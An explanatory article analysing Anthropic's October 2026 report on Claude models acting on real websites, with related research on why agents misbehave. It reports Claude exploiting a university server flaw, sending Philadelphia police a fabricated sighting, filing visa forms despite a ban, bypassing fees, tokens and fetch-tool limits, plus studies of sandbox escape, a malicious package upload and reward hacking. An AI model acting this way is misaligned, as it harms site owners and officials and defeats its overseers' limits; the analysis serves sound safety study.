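# Anthropic's October 2026 report on Claude's unintended actions on real websites

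## What the report covers and the tests it came from

On October 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models did to other people's websites and servers. Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason and produce computer code. Some of the actions happened while Anthropic was testing the models, and others while its staff were using them for work. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

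The company sorts the actions into four categories:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in the server's software.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, which is a string of characters that a website uses to decide who may reach certain data.
- Claude used URL shorteners, services that turn a long web address into a short one, to get around limits in its fetch tool, the tool through which it retrieves web pages.

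These have less in common than a single list suggests. In the first and third categories Claude got past a barrier on somebody else's system. In the fourth the barrier was a limit on Claude's own tool, and the outside service was only the means of getting round it. The second involved no barrier at all, since a public web form accepts text from anyone. What connects them is Anthropic's term "unintended", which refers to what the people running Claude wanted. The term leaves open how deliberately the model went about each step, and it carries no judgment about whether the action broke a law or did any damage. (Anthropic's own judgment is that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".)

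More than one model acted this way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes examples involving Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line, and Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, from its most capable line.

### Agents, evaluations, transcripts and sandboxes

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps without a person approving each one. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with each answer. An agent receives a task and a list of tools. It writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, single runs of this loop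 lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours with no human turns.

An evaluation is a test in which a model receives set tasks and people or software grade its conduct or results. Testers may run the same evaluation hundreds or thousands of times. Each run leaves a transcript, a full record of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Most of the cases in the October report were found in a review of such transcripts. A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did, because it contains the actual requests and replies, but weaker evidence of why, because models do not always write down everything that influences their choices. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation in its September analysis.

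A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on August 31, 2026, sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and should connect only to the interface for exchanging text with the model. Testers should check this before every evaluation. A sandbox can fail because an agent finds a flaw and breaks out, or because the people who set it up left a way out by mistake. When testers connect an agent to the internet on purpose, it can reach a stranger's server without either failure, so any protection has to come from the model's own conduct, the limits on its tools and any monitoring.

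### Three settings

Anthropic's search for cases began with cybersecurity evaluations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that, according to the company, testers instruct the model to look for weaknesses in a practice system or to attack it, and the internet is meant to be off. In a common format, the "capture the flag" challenge, the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and must retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from that machine. Testers usually remove the safeguards that would block hacking in a released model, to measure what the model can do. Anthropic noted in its July 30 report on earlier incidents that the models still had their safety training, and that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. That separation protects Anthropic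 and its customers, but everyone else depends on the sandbox to keep the model off the internet, and in the incidents that the company reported in July and September, somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

Some cybersecurity tests have internet access by design. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used to enable internet access in its own cyber tests but no longer does so as standard.

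In a live-internet evaluation, by contrast, Anthropic deliberately gives Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks, which need not involve hacking. Bot Mutiny describes one automated test in which Claude invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them, under a short list of prohibitions such as not logging in and not making purchases. During this test, Claude sent an invented tip to a police department. Random selection gives testers a wide variety of pages with little effort, but it also means that nobody checks beforehand whether an agent should be experimenting on a given page.

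The third setting is Anthropic's internal use of Claude, where employees give agents actual work. One of the cases of gated data arose during a researcher's statistics project. This setting is the closest of the three to what paying customers do, because a person wants the result and there is no grader or exercise. It is also a large setting. Anthropic wrote in August that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring. The most autonomous of these agents ran either in sandboxes or under classifiers, which are automatic filters that check what an agent is about to do.

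The police tip and the statistics project came from settings where Claude was supposed to use the real web, so the accidentally open connection behind the July and September incidents does not explain them.

### Why a laboratory tests on real websites

Companies sell agents as tools for searching the web and operating a computer, and buyers want to know how well they do this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lists agentic search, computer use and real-world professional work among the abilities it tested. A mock website contains only the difficulties its builders thought of. Once customers use an agent on the real web, it will also meet servers that go down, data that costs money and forms with unexpected purposes.

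Safety is another reason to make tests realistic. A model may act differently when it identifies its environment as a simulation, so its behavior there, good or bad, is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Anthropic ran into this problem in September when it tested newer models in a simulation of one of its earlier incidents. The models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, Anthropic was unsure how far the results would carry over to the real world.

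Live web access can spoil a test as well as improve it. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but some of its answers have leaked online. Anthropic reported in a revision to its Claude Opus 4.6 system card that better checks had flagged 11 problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, and the agents still got eight of them right. The correction was small, lowering the score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, and it affected only Anthropic.

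The more serious risk is to people who never agreed to take part. The owner of a website that an agent visits during a test has no say in the agent's instructions and usually doesn't know a test is under way. Repeated runs increase the risk. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a tester who performs 20,000 runs should expect it to happen about twice, and on the live web each occurrence affects someone.

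Anthropic warned in August that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the challenge and are then more likely to stray outside its intended scope. The company therefore asks outside cyber testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. That is reasonable when the testers built the target machine themselves, but nobody can promise that a task on someone else's website will stay solvable, since the site may go down or start charging a fee between runs.

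The August guidance allowed internet access for evaluations that needed it, but only if testers could reliably detect and stop a run that left its declared scope. By October, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was good enough.

### How the report differs from system cards and risk reports

Anthropic already published two kinds of document about the safety of its models. One is the system card, which comes out with each new model and describes its abilities, the tests it went through and its known faults. Anthropic does revise its cards, as the BrowseComp correction shows, but each card is still organised around one model at the time of its release. This format isn't well suited to reporting conduct that comes to light months later across several models.

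Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. In each report, it argues for an overall conclusion. In the 2025 pilot, it argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out lesser misbehaviour, such as flattering users or rigging code to pass a particular test, and an invented message to a police department would carry very little weight in an argument about catastrophe.

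The October report falls between the two. It describes individual cases, whichever model was involved, and its publication did not depend on a new release or a threat of catastrophe. Anthropic had announced in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour beyond its system cards, with clear criteria for what it would report and when. The October report came out a month later, as part of an effort to publish what Anthropic called "more frequent standalone reports". The assessment of the British institute's tests followed on October 23, alongside an independent report.

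### Which organisations the report names

Anthropic said it chose not to name the organisations whose systems Claude acted on because names could expose weaknesses in those systems and because the organisations had asked not to be named. For the same reasons, it described each case in less detail than it otherwise would have. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

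The first reason is strong where Claude exploited a software flaw, because a name and a description together could lead an attacker to a server that its owner has not yet fixed. It is much weaker where Claude used a form that anyone can fill in, so the justification there has to rest mostly on the organisation's wish for privacy.

Rijo points out that two names do appear in the report. One is da.gd, a URL shortener whose operator contacted Anthropic. The other is the Philadelphia Police Department, which had identified itself in a press release on the day Anthropic added a note about it to the end of the report. Because the department went public, readers can compare its account of the false tip with Anthropic's, which outsiders can't do for organisations that stay anonymous.

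The policy makes the October report less detailed than the September one, for which Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident so that other researchers could build on the analysis. Rijo notes that the October report also omits the total number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and how often the behaviours occurred. Confidentiality does not explain these omissions, because Anthropic could have published all three figures without identifying a vulnerable server.

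## Forms submitted to police and the State Department

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department an invented tip about an unsolved killing. In May and August, another of Anthropic's models sent the US State Department 20 visa applications. These two cases are easier to check than most because both agencies have confirmed receiving something. But Anthropic holds the transcripts, so what the models were doing at the time is known only from its account.

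### The invented tip

The tip came from the test in which Claude invented its own tasks for random pages. On July 18, one of those pages was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. It was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes as a public website where people can share information about unsolved killings. Sending a tip is the obvious task on such a page, and Claude sent one at 11:27 p.m. local time, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

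Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive. They did not mention forms.

The message began, "I may have information regarding this case." Claude then claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a particular street around the time of the killing, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic pointed out that the page did not describe the perpetrator. The street name came from the page, so the tip added only an invented sighting to what the police already knew.

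Claude also left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). That was consistent with the ban on entering personal data, but it meant that an investigator who took the message seriously could not have replied to ask what the person looked like or when the sighting took place.

The tip was too vague to identify a suspect on its own. But police sometimes know more about a suspect than they publish. If investigators had a description that was not on the page, they could have taken the tip to mean that the suspect was near the scene.

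### Eighty-one days before the police knew

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 9 | The police and Anthropic each make the case public | 83 |

The police statement gives the September 28 date and attributes it to Anthropic. After the company notified them, the police searched the website's tip records and found the submission marked as spam. They told the Associated Press that it had never gone forward for investigation, in a story Fortune published as *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

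Anthropic also told the police that it would disclose the case that Friday, according to *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. The department therefore had two days' notice, and it published its own account that Friday before Anthropic did. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House responded the same day with a reporting mandate for AI companies.

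The police objected to the false tip and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to three months, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police.

The order in which Anthropic searched its transcripts explains much of the 72-day delay. The review began in July with the cybersecurity tests. As Rijo recounts, Anthropic later widened it to tests with deliberate internet access, but looked first for incidents as serious as those it had already reported. A short message typed into a web form during a browsing test was therefore a low priority. That order was reasonable for a search after the fact, but the complaint about detection still stands, because Anthropic was letting a model act on strangers' websites and did not notice for ten weeks that the model had written to the police.

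The search order cannot explain the nine days after the discovery. Anthropic may have needed some of that time to check the transcript and prepare notices to the other agencies, but it could have sent the police a short warning before finishing its report. According to 杨, a company spokesperson declined to add anything to the report when the New York Times asked about the incidents.

The delay mattered because the police could not have told from the message that it was a test or that a machine had written it. The spam label kept it away from investigators, but the text stayed in the tip records, and until October 7 anyone who found it there would have had to treat it as a possible witness statement.

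The department also said in its statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It wanted Anthropic to stop such incidents from affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge". That would cover even a harmless test message, since the city had not agreed to a test. The police did not disclose which killing the tip concerned, ABC News reports.

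### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic had not named the agency that received the visa applications, but the New York Times identified it as the State Department, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The model submitted the applications through the department's public website, and they were for nonimmigrant visas (for temporary stays such as tourism or study). It sent one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

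By Anthropic's account, which 杨 relays from the New York Times, the model was an unreleased research model, not Claude Haiku 4.5, and was not among the most capable ("frontier") models. It was asked to fill in a mock government form. Either the mock form failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. The model then went to the website that hosts the real form and submitted that instead.

Some retellings mention only the loading failure, which makes it sound as if the testers' equipment broke down. If the model closed the page, it made the first mistake. Both may have happened, in different runs. In either case, the model could have reported that the practice form was unavailable.

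According to 杨, the model had also been expressly forbidden to submit the visa form, and Fortune reports that it submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". So it departed from the exercise both by replacing the mock form with the real one and by submitting it. The visa case is therefore a worse failure to follow instructions than the Philadelphia case, where Claude Haiku 4.5's list of prohibitions did not mention forms.

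*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes the applications as incomplete. This detail is less well supported than the rest of the story, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that the model left parts of the form blank, or that later steps, such as paying a fee and attending an interview, never followed. The article also refers to agents escaping their test environments, but the events it describes do not include a break-out. The model had access to the public internet and opened a public page.

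That access may not have been necessary. A test built around one mock form usually needs far fewer websites than the Philadelphia test did. If the exercise required nothing else from the web, the testers could have limited the browser to the mock form's address, and the run would then have ended if the form failed to load.

The dates are also awkward for Anthropic. Nineteen applications in one month is what one would expect if a faulty test ran repeatedly, and the company had begun reviewing transcripts in July. If someone had noticed the single application in May, Anthropic would have had more than two months to fix the test before the other 19 went out. But a form-filling exercise with a weaker model would not have looked like a priority.

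### What stopped the forms from doing harm

The police and the State Department were protected by how each handled the form it received. Anthropic's own precautions did not stop either submission.

In Philadelphia, the tip was labeled as spam. Officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether software or a person made the decision. The blank contact fields may have been the reason, but many real tips are anonymous too. It is hard to say whether a second tip like it, or one with an invented name and telephone number, would also have been labeled as spam.

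The State Department told reporters that it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were not compromised, according to Cross. This does not show that an official had recognised the applications as false, because they may simply have been left untouched. The May application was apparently still unprocessed when the August ones came to light, at least two months later, which suggests that it was stalled rather than waiting its turn. A visa application normally goes no further until the applicant pays and appears for an interview, and an AI agent cannot attend one. A consular officer would have had to approve even a complete and convincing form before the department issued a visa.

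A police tip line has no comparable barrier. Police deliberately accept unverified statements from strangers, because some witnesses are unsure of what they saw and others are afraid to give their names. The tip was therefore more likely than the State Department form to waste an official's time, even though the model that sent it had broken no explicit rule about forms. Police could screen tips more strictly to block messages like Claude's, but they would risk losing real ones.

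## A server flaw, gated data and link shorteners

The police and visa forms were open to anyone. In the other three categories, Claude got past something that should have stopped or limited it.

### Commands on a university's server

The server belonged to a university, Rijo reports, and Claude ran commands on it through what Anthropic calls "a basic flaw in software".

Injection flaws are the textbook example of a basic fault that can let an outsider do this. A server should treat whatever a visitor types as data, so if someone enters a surname in a search box, the server should only look it up. An injection flaw causes the software to run some input as a command.

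Running commands on someone else's server is serious even if nothing breaks, because it can give a person access to more than the owner chose to publish. Depending on the compromised program's permissions, that person may be able to read private files, alter records or reach other machines on the same network. An owner who learns of the intrusion can't assume that the visitor did none of this, so staff have to go through the logs, look for changed files and perhaps replace passwords.

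Anthropic could make that work easier because it holds the transcript of the run, and few victims of an intrusion get such a record from the intruder's side. But the university could not learn from it whether somebody else had used the same flaw earlier, which is possible because the flaw was basic enough for other people to find.

Exploiting a "basic" flaw is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended system. The flaw's simplicity doesn't affect whether Claude was entitled to use it. Professional security testers get the owner's agreement before they try to break in, and a researcher who finds a flaw by accident should normally report it and leave it alone.

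In a capture-the-flag test, a model often succeeds by running commands on the target machine. Doing the same on a university's server is an intrusion, even though the two machines may respond in exactly the same way. The difference is whether the owner has consented, which an agent has to work out from its instructions and from what it knows about whose machine it has reached. A person who asks Claude for some result cannot consent on the university's behalf.

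Anthropic was evidently in touch with at least some of the affected organisations. When a server has a flaw, private contact with its owner is more useful than a public report, because the owner has to fix the flaw.

### Data behind a token or a fee

In the gated-data cases, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee and reused access tokens, according to Rijo. The researcher's statistics project is also a gated-data case.

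Website operators require tokens to control who gets their data, or on what terms. They may issue tokens only to people who have registered and accepted their conditions. The server typically checks that a token is valid, but it may have no way to check whether the sender is the person or program the operator meant to admit. An agent therefore can't treat a successful request as proof that it had permission.

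How serious it is to reuse a token depends on what it represents. Some tokens represent a particular person's account, so anyone else who uses one is in effect impersonating that person. Others do little more than help a website manage its traffic. Misusing one of those may still break the website's terms, but it isn't impersonation and doesn't necessarily reveal anything private.

An agency that charges for data will usually give it to anyone who pays. When a query goes unpaid, the agency loses the fee, which may be trivial for one query. But an agent can send queries much faster than a person, so the same workaround could become expensive if it ran many times. Fees can also discourage people from collecting records in bulk. If the records are about individuals, this gives those individuals some protection, which they lose when someone finds a way to search without paying.

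The state agency charged for its data, and leaving the database open to unpaid queries didn't cancel the fee. Anthropic itself describes Claude's conduct as "working around a restriction", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the data was simply open. In Claude's defense, the agency's records may be public, and the agency did a poor job of enforcing its price.

Rijo, summarizing the report, describes Claude as "breaking past access controls". That description fits the server case and the token that a website uses to keep people out. It is harsher when applied to an unpaid query, because the agency was willing to provide the data and the dispute is over the price.

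An agent that meets a fee or a token requirement can easily tell the researcher it is working for, who can then pay, apply for access, or use another source. If the agent works around the restriction without mentioning it, the researcher loses that choice. They could also publish a statistic based on data they had no right to use, and learn about it only when the provider complains.

In real work, an employee may build on the result of a bad run, whereas a tester can discard it.

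### Link shorteners and da.gd

Claude used outside link shorteners to get around limits on its fetch tool. These limits serve different purposes, and some exist to protect private data. Willison (2025) singled out the rule that the tool "cannot fetch arbitrary URLs that Claude generates" as the most protective. An attacker can hide instructions in a text that Claude will read, telling it to put private information into a web address and open that address, which would send the information to the attacker. The rule prevents this by stopping Claude from opening web addresses it makes up.

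Willison also saw a weakness in the tool's rules, which let Claude open any address that appears in a user's message. Many applications insert text from untrusted sources into those messages.

Link shorteners most obviously defeat caps on the length of an address. Such a cap is closer to a technical restriction than a privacy safeguard, and getting around it need not put anyone's data at risk. It would be much more worrying if Claude got around a rule about which addresses it may open, because that rule is there in case somebody has tricked the model.

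A link shortener stores a long address and sends anyone who opens the short one to the original page. Claude used these services in roughly the way anyone would, so these cases are very different from the intrusion on the university's server. But the services' operators had not agreed to help an AI agent avoid its developer's limits.

Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd contacted Anthropic. Operators of link shorteners have good reason to care about unusual use. Odgerel, Nosyk and colleagues explain in *Short Path to Phishing* that people commonly use shorteners to share long links on platforms with character limits, but criminals also use them to hide where a link leads and to get past security filters. Short links from phishing campaigns, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, then end up on popular blocklists. That can trigger complaints to the companies and registries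 that manage internet domain names. Odgerel and colleagues point out that these complaints misattribute the abuse, since a shortener can be blamed for a page that somebody else runs.

Claude used short links to retrieve pages for itself, which is very different from a criminal using them to lure a person to a fraudulent site. In both cases, though, the short link gets past a check that the full address would have failed. A filter that checks only the short link can detect the name of the shortening service but not the destination.

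Link shorteners also pose a smaller privacy risk. Web addresses sometimes contain search terms or identifiers, and shortening an address gives all of it to the service. An agent that did this during internal work could reveal information about an employee's project to an outsider, even if the page itself was harmless.

### Whose rule Claude crossed

| What Claude did | Whose rule it crossed | Who could have allowed it |
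|---|---|---|
| Ran commands through a software flaw | The university's | The university |
| Reused access tokens | The website's that required the token | That website |
| Queried a database without paying | The state agency's | The agency, normally in return for the fee |
| Used shorteners to get around the fetch tool's limits | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

The last column divides the cases most clearly. Anthropic could have raised the limit on its fetch tool, and then the shortener cases would not have broken any of Anthropic's rules. It could also have given an agent a budget for data. But neither Anthropic nor any employee or tester using the model could have authorized Claude to run commands on a university's server.

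The most serious rule, against exploiting software flaws, was also the one a website owner is least likely to state. A state agency has to publish its fee so that people know what to pay, but a university doesn't post a notice asking visitors not to exploit flaws in its software, partly because it may not know about the flaws and partly because it expects people to understand the rule already. An agent that looks only for explicit prohibitions will therefore miss some of the most important rules. The tip to the Philadelphia police raised the same problem.

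The link shortener cases were the mildest of the three categories for outsiders. They matter more to Anthropic, which relies partly on tool limits when an agent has access to the live web. If Claude treats such limits as obstacles to finishing a task, they give less protection than their designers intended, including to the owners of websites Claude later visits.

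## Why Claude took these actions

Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in the October report to what it calls "persistence". Fortune quotes the company's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

This explanation fits the link shorteners almost exactly, since Claude met a limit on its fetch tool and used an outside service to get past it. It also fits the gated data, which required a fee or a token, and the visa applications, which Claude sent after losing its practice form. The fit is less certain for the university server, because an agent may exploit a flaw either after every permitted method has failed or because exploiting it is quickest. The explanation does not fit the Philadelphia tip, because nothing had blocked Claude. It was carrying out its assigned task, which was to invent something to do on a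 page and then do it.

Calling Claude persistent describes what it did when it was blocked, but doesn't explain why it chose a workaround instead of reporting the problem. Part of the difficulty is that users often want persistence. If a page fails to load, a useful agent tries again or looks for another copy, but a demand for payment calls for a different response. Claude receives both obstacles as a few lines of text from a tool, and has to work out whether each is a technical fault or a restriction someone imposed on purpose.

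Anthropic had seen similar conduct before. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company disclosed in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorization and aggressively acquired authentication tokens. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that model's system card, puts the rate at which it circumvented restrictions below 0.01 percent of completions (single model responses), so a million completions could still include almost a hundred cases.

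### What the Philadelphia instructions left out

The tip is the clearest case of a gap in the instructions, since none of the five prohibitions that Bot Mutiny lists covered forms.

| What the instructions forbade | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Logging in | Did not log in |
| Creating an account | Created none |
| Entering personal data | Left the name and contact fields blank |
| Making a purchase | Bought nothing |
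| Submitting anything destructive | Submitted an invented sighting |

Claude clearly kept to the first four. Whether it kept to the fifth depends on what "destructive" means. In computing, the word usually refers to deleting or damaging data, and the tip did neither. But a detective might reasonably call a false witness statement destructive.

If the testers had instead written, "Do not deceive people outside this test or waste their time," Claude would have had to consider who would read the form and what they might do next. Police staff would read it, and they might believe the sighting and spend time on it, so the tip breaks both parts of that rule, however the form is classified. The police department itself objected to the deception. According to The Straits Times, it criticized an AI system for "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge" of a killing.

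A list of prohibitions covers only what its writers thought of, and these testers were sending Claude to random pages. A literal ban on forms would have stopped Claude from searching a library catalog, because websites usually build search boxes as forms. It also would not have covered a live chat with an employee. The general rule allows the catalog search and forbids a made-up conversation with the employee. However, it relies on the model to notice that a person may be affected, which Claude may have failed to do in Philadelphia.

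Testers can also list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. Anthropic partly took this approach in its August guidance, which asked outside cyber testers to state the targets and permitted actions in every prompt. Anthropic also told them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, the model is left without a rule. The Philadelphia prohibitions were already instructions, so the advice on phrasing would have made no difference there.

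But the gap explains only why the instructions didn't prevent the tip. A temporary worker given the same five prohibitions would be very unlikely to send the police a false sighting, because people don't assume such a list covers all their duties. The task itself may have encouraged the tip, because Claude had to make up an example task and may have treated the contents of the form as more material to make up.

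*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents misbehave in simulations, distinguishes a model that fails to recognize a harm from one that recognizes it and goes ahead, and argues that the two need different safeguards. Haiku 4.5's care with personal data makes it more likely that the model failed to recognize the harm in Philadelphia, since it was evidently trying to stay within its instructions. This is only modest evidence, because a model can follow one rule carefully and still disregard a harm that no rule covers.

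Better instructions would not have been enough in the visa case, where the model ignored an express ban.

### Mistaking a real site for a practice one

The visa model might have confused the real form with the mock one, or assumed that the real one was part of the exercise. This explanation is much weaker in other cases. The researcher's statistics project was real work and involved no practice site that the model could have confused with a real one. In Philadelphia, the bans on purchases and personal data were a hint that the pages were real, since there would be little reason for them on an imitation website.

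Anthropic gave this kind of explanation in July, when it first reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, the company blamed infrastructure and operational errors and argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It thought a prompt with a clear scope might have prevented all the attacks.

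By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. After a closer study, it identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that tend to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could cause harm. One of the cases showed that a model can be reckless without misreading its situation.

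The study relied heavily on resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edit what the model has just read, and run the model again from there. They repeat this many times with different edits, and another model grades whether the harmful action occurs. For longer continuations, a Claude model also simulates the tools' replies. If the tested model behaves differently when it sees stronger signs that a system is real, those signs probably influence its decisions. If it behaves the same way, its stated belief about the system probably didn't cause its behavior.

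#### Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository while maintaining that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, and added evidence that the internet was real, such as security certificate details. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the evidence.

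A more explicit edit worked better. Researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never continued with its original method of uploading the package, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload one. It could therefore respond to evidence that a system was real, but only when that evidence was unambiguous.

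The model could also read the weaker evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real only three times, or for about 1 percent of its actions. The difference suggests that the preceding hours of work had biased its interpretation.

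The model's answers to questions also changed over the run. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By around its 250th action, the figure was about 15 percent. Separately, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question and 27 percent when the researchers described its answer as a private note. This difference looks suspicious, but Anthropic considered it small and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

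#### Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the fictional target had the same name. It almost never questioned that assumption. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, whereas evidence that the situation was real had done little to stop Mythos 5.

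#### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if a user message reminded it to interact only with the systems named in its task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40 percent when it had taken three. Anthropic called this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

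This weakens the company's July suggestion about clear prompts. Telling a model what is in scope helps a lot, but an instruction given at the start of a long run may influence the model much less by the time it meets an obstacle.

The exact percentages may be off, because other models did much of the grading and because researchers restarted the model partway through runs that had already gone wrong. It may simply have continued a pattern it found in the transcript. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions, such as the gap between 90 and 40 percent, than in any single rate.

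### What carries over to the October cases

Anthropic studied the October cases less deeply, so these findings can suggest explanations for them but cannot confirm any.

Recklessness carries over most easily to the university server, where Claude risked harm to a stranger's system, and least easily to the link shorteners.

The visa case resembles Opus 4.7's mistake. The real form served the same purpose as the mock one and the model could reach it, so it may have assumed that the real site was an acceptable substitute. That would explain why it went to the site, but not why it ignored the ban on submitting. The momentum effect might explain why it ignored the ban, if it had taken many steps since reading it. But Anthropic measured that effect in cyberattacks that ran for many hours, and filling in a form takes far fewer steps.

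Biased reasoning is the hardest of the findings to apply, because researchers need to show that a model had evidence against what it was doing and explained it away. In the gated-data cases, Claude might have persuaded itself that an unpaid query was acceptable because the database answered it, or it might just as well not have thought about the fee. Both would look the same to the state agency, and only the model's reasoning could help to tell them apart. That reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Anthropic disclosed in August that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this can teach a model to hide what it is really thinking.

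The September incidents also happened under very different conditions. Testers had given the models a fictional target to hack and told them they had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. But the statistics project was ordinary use, and Claude still worked around an access restriction. This was far milder than attacking a company, so Anthropic may well be right about the severe behavior, but a model can evidently treat other people's restrictions as obstacles even without a hacking assignment.

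The behavior also occurs without an accidental internet connection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which had internet access by design. The same model usually stayed within bounds on the same evaluation, so chance plays a large part in whether a given run goes wrong. In the September study, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the runs when Anthropic resampled the incident.

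There is little evidence in any of these cases that Claude had aims of its own. In the October cases, it was trying to finish what somebody had asked it to do. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in the September incidents. Models can act on their own aims in simulations, however. Lynch and colleagues placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without authorization in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

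### Training that rewards finishing the task

If Claude was trying too hard to finish its tasks, its training is an obvious possible cause. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is supposed to reflect whether the model did the task properly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

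Impossible training tasks are particularly harmful. Suppose a task asks for a program that passes a certain test, but an error in the test makes every correct program fail. Honest attempts score zero, and so does reporting that the test is broken, so the model can score only by tampering with the test. Over many such tasks, the model learns to look for another way when it can't succeed by proper means, which is very close to Anthropic's definition of persistence.

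Anthropic reported in August that training tasks of this kind, along with tasks that are merely easy to cheat on, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks together with their tools and scoring) that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

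The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that reward hacking in training can cause reckless behavior. It is weaker evidence about the October cases, because Anthropic deliberately trained one model on a concentrated set of 80 flawed environments, while the training of its production models mixed such flaws with many sound tasks.

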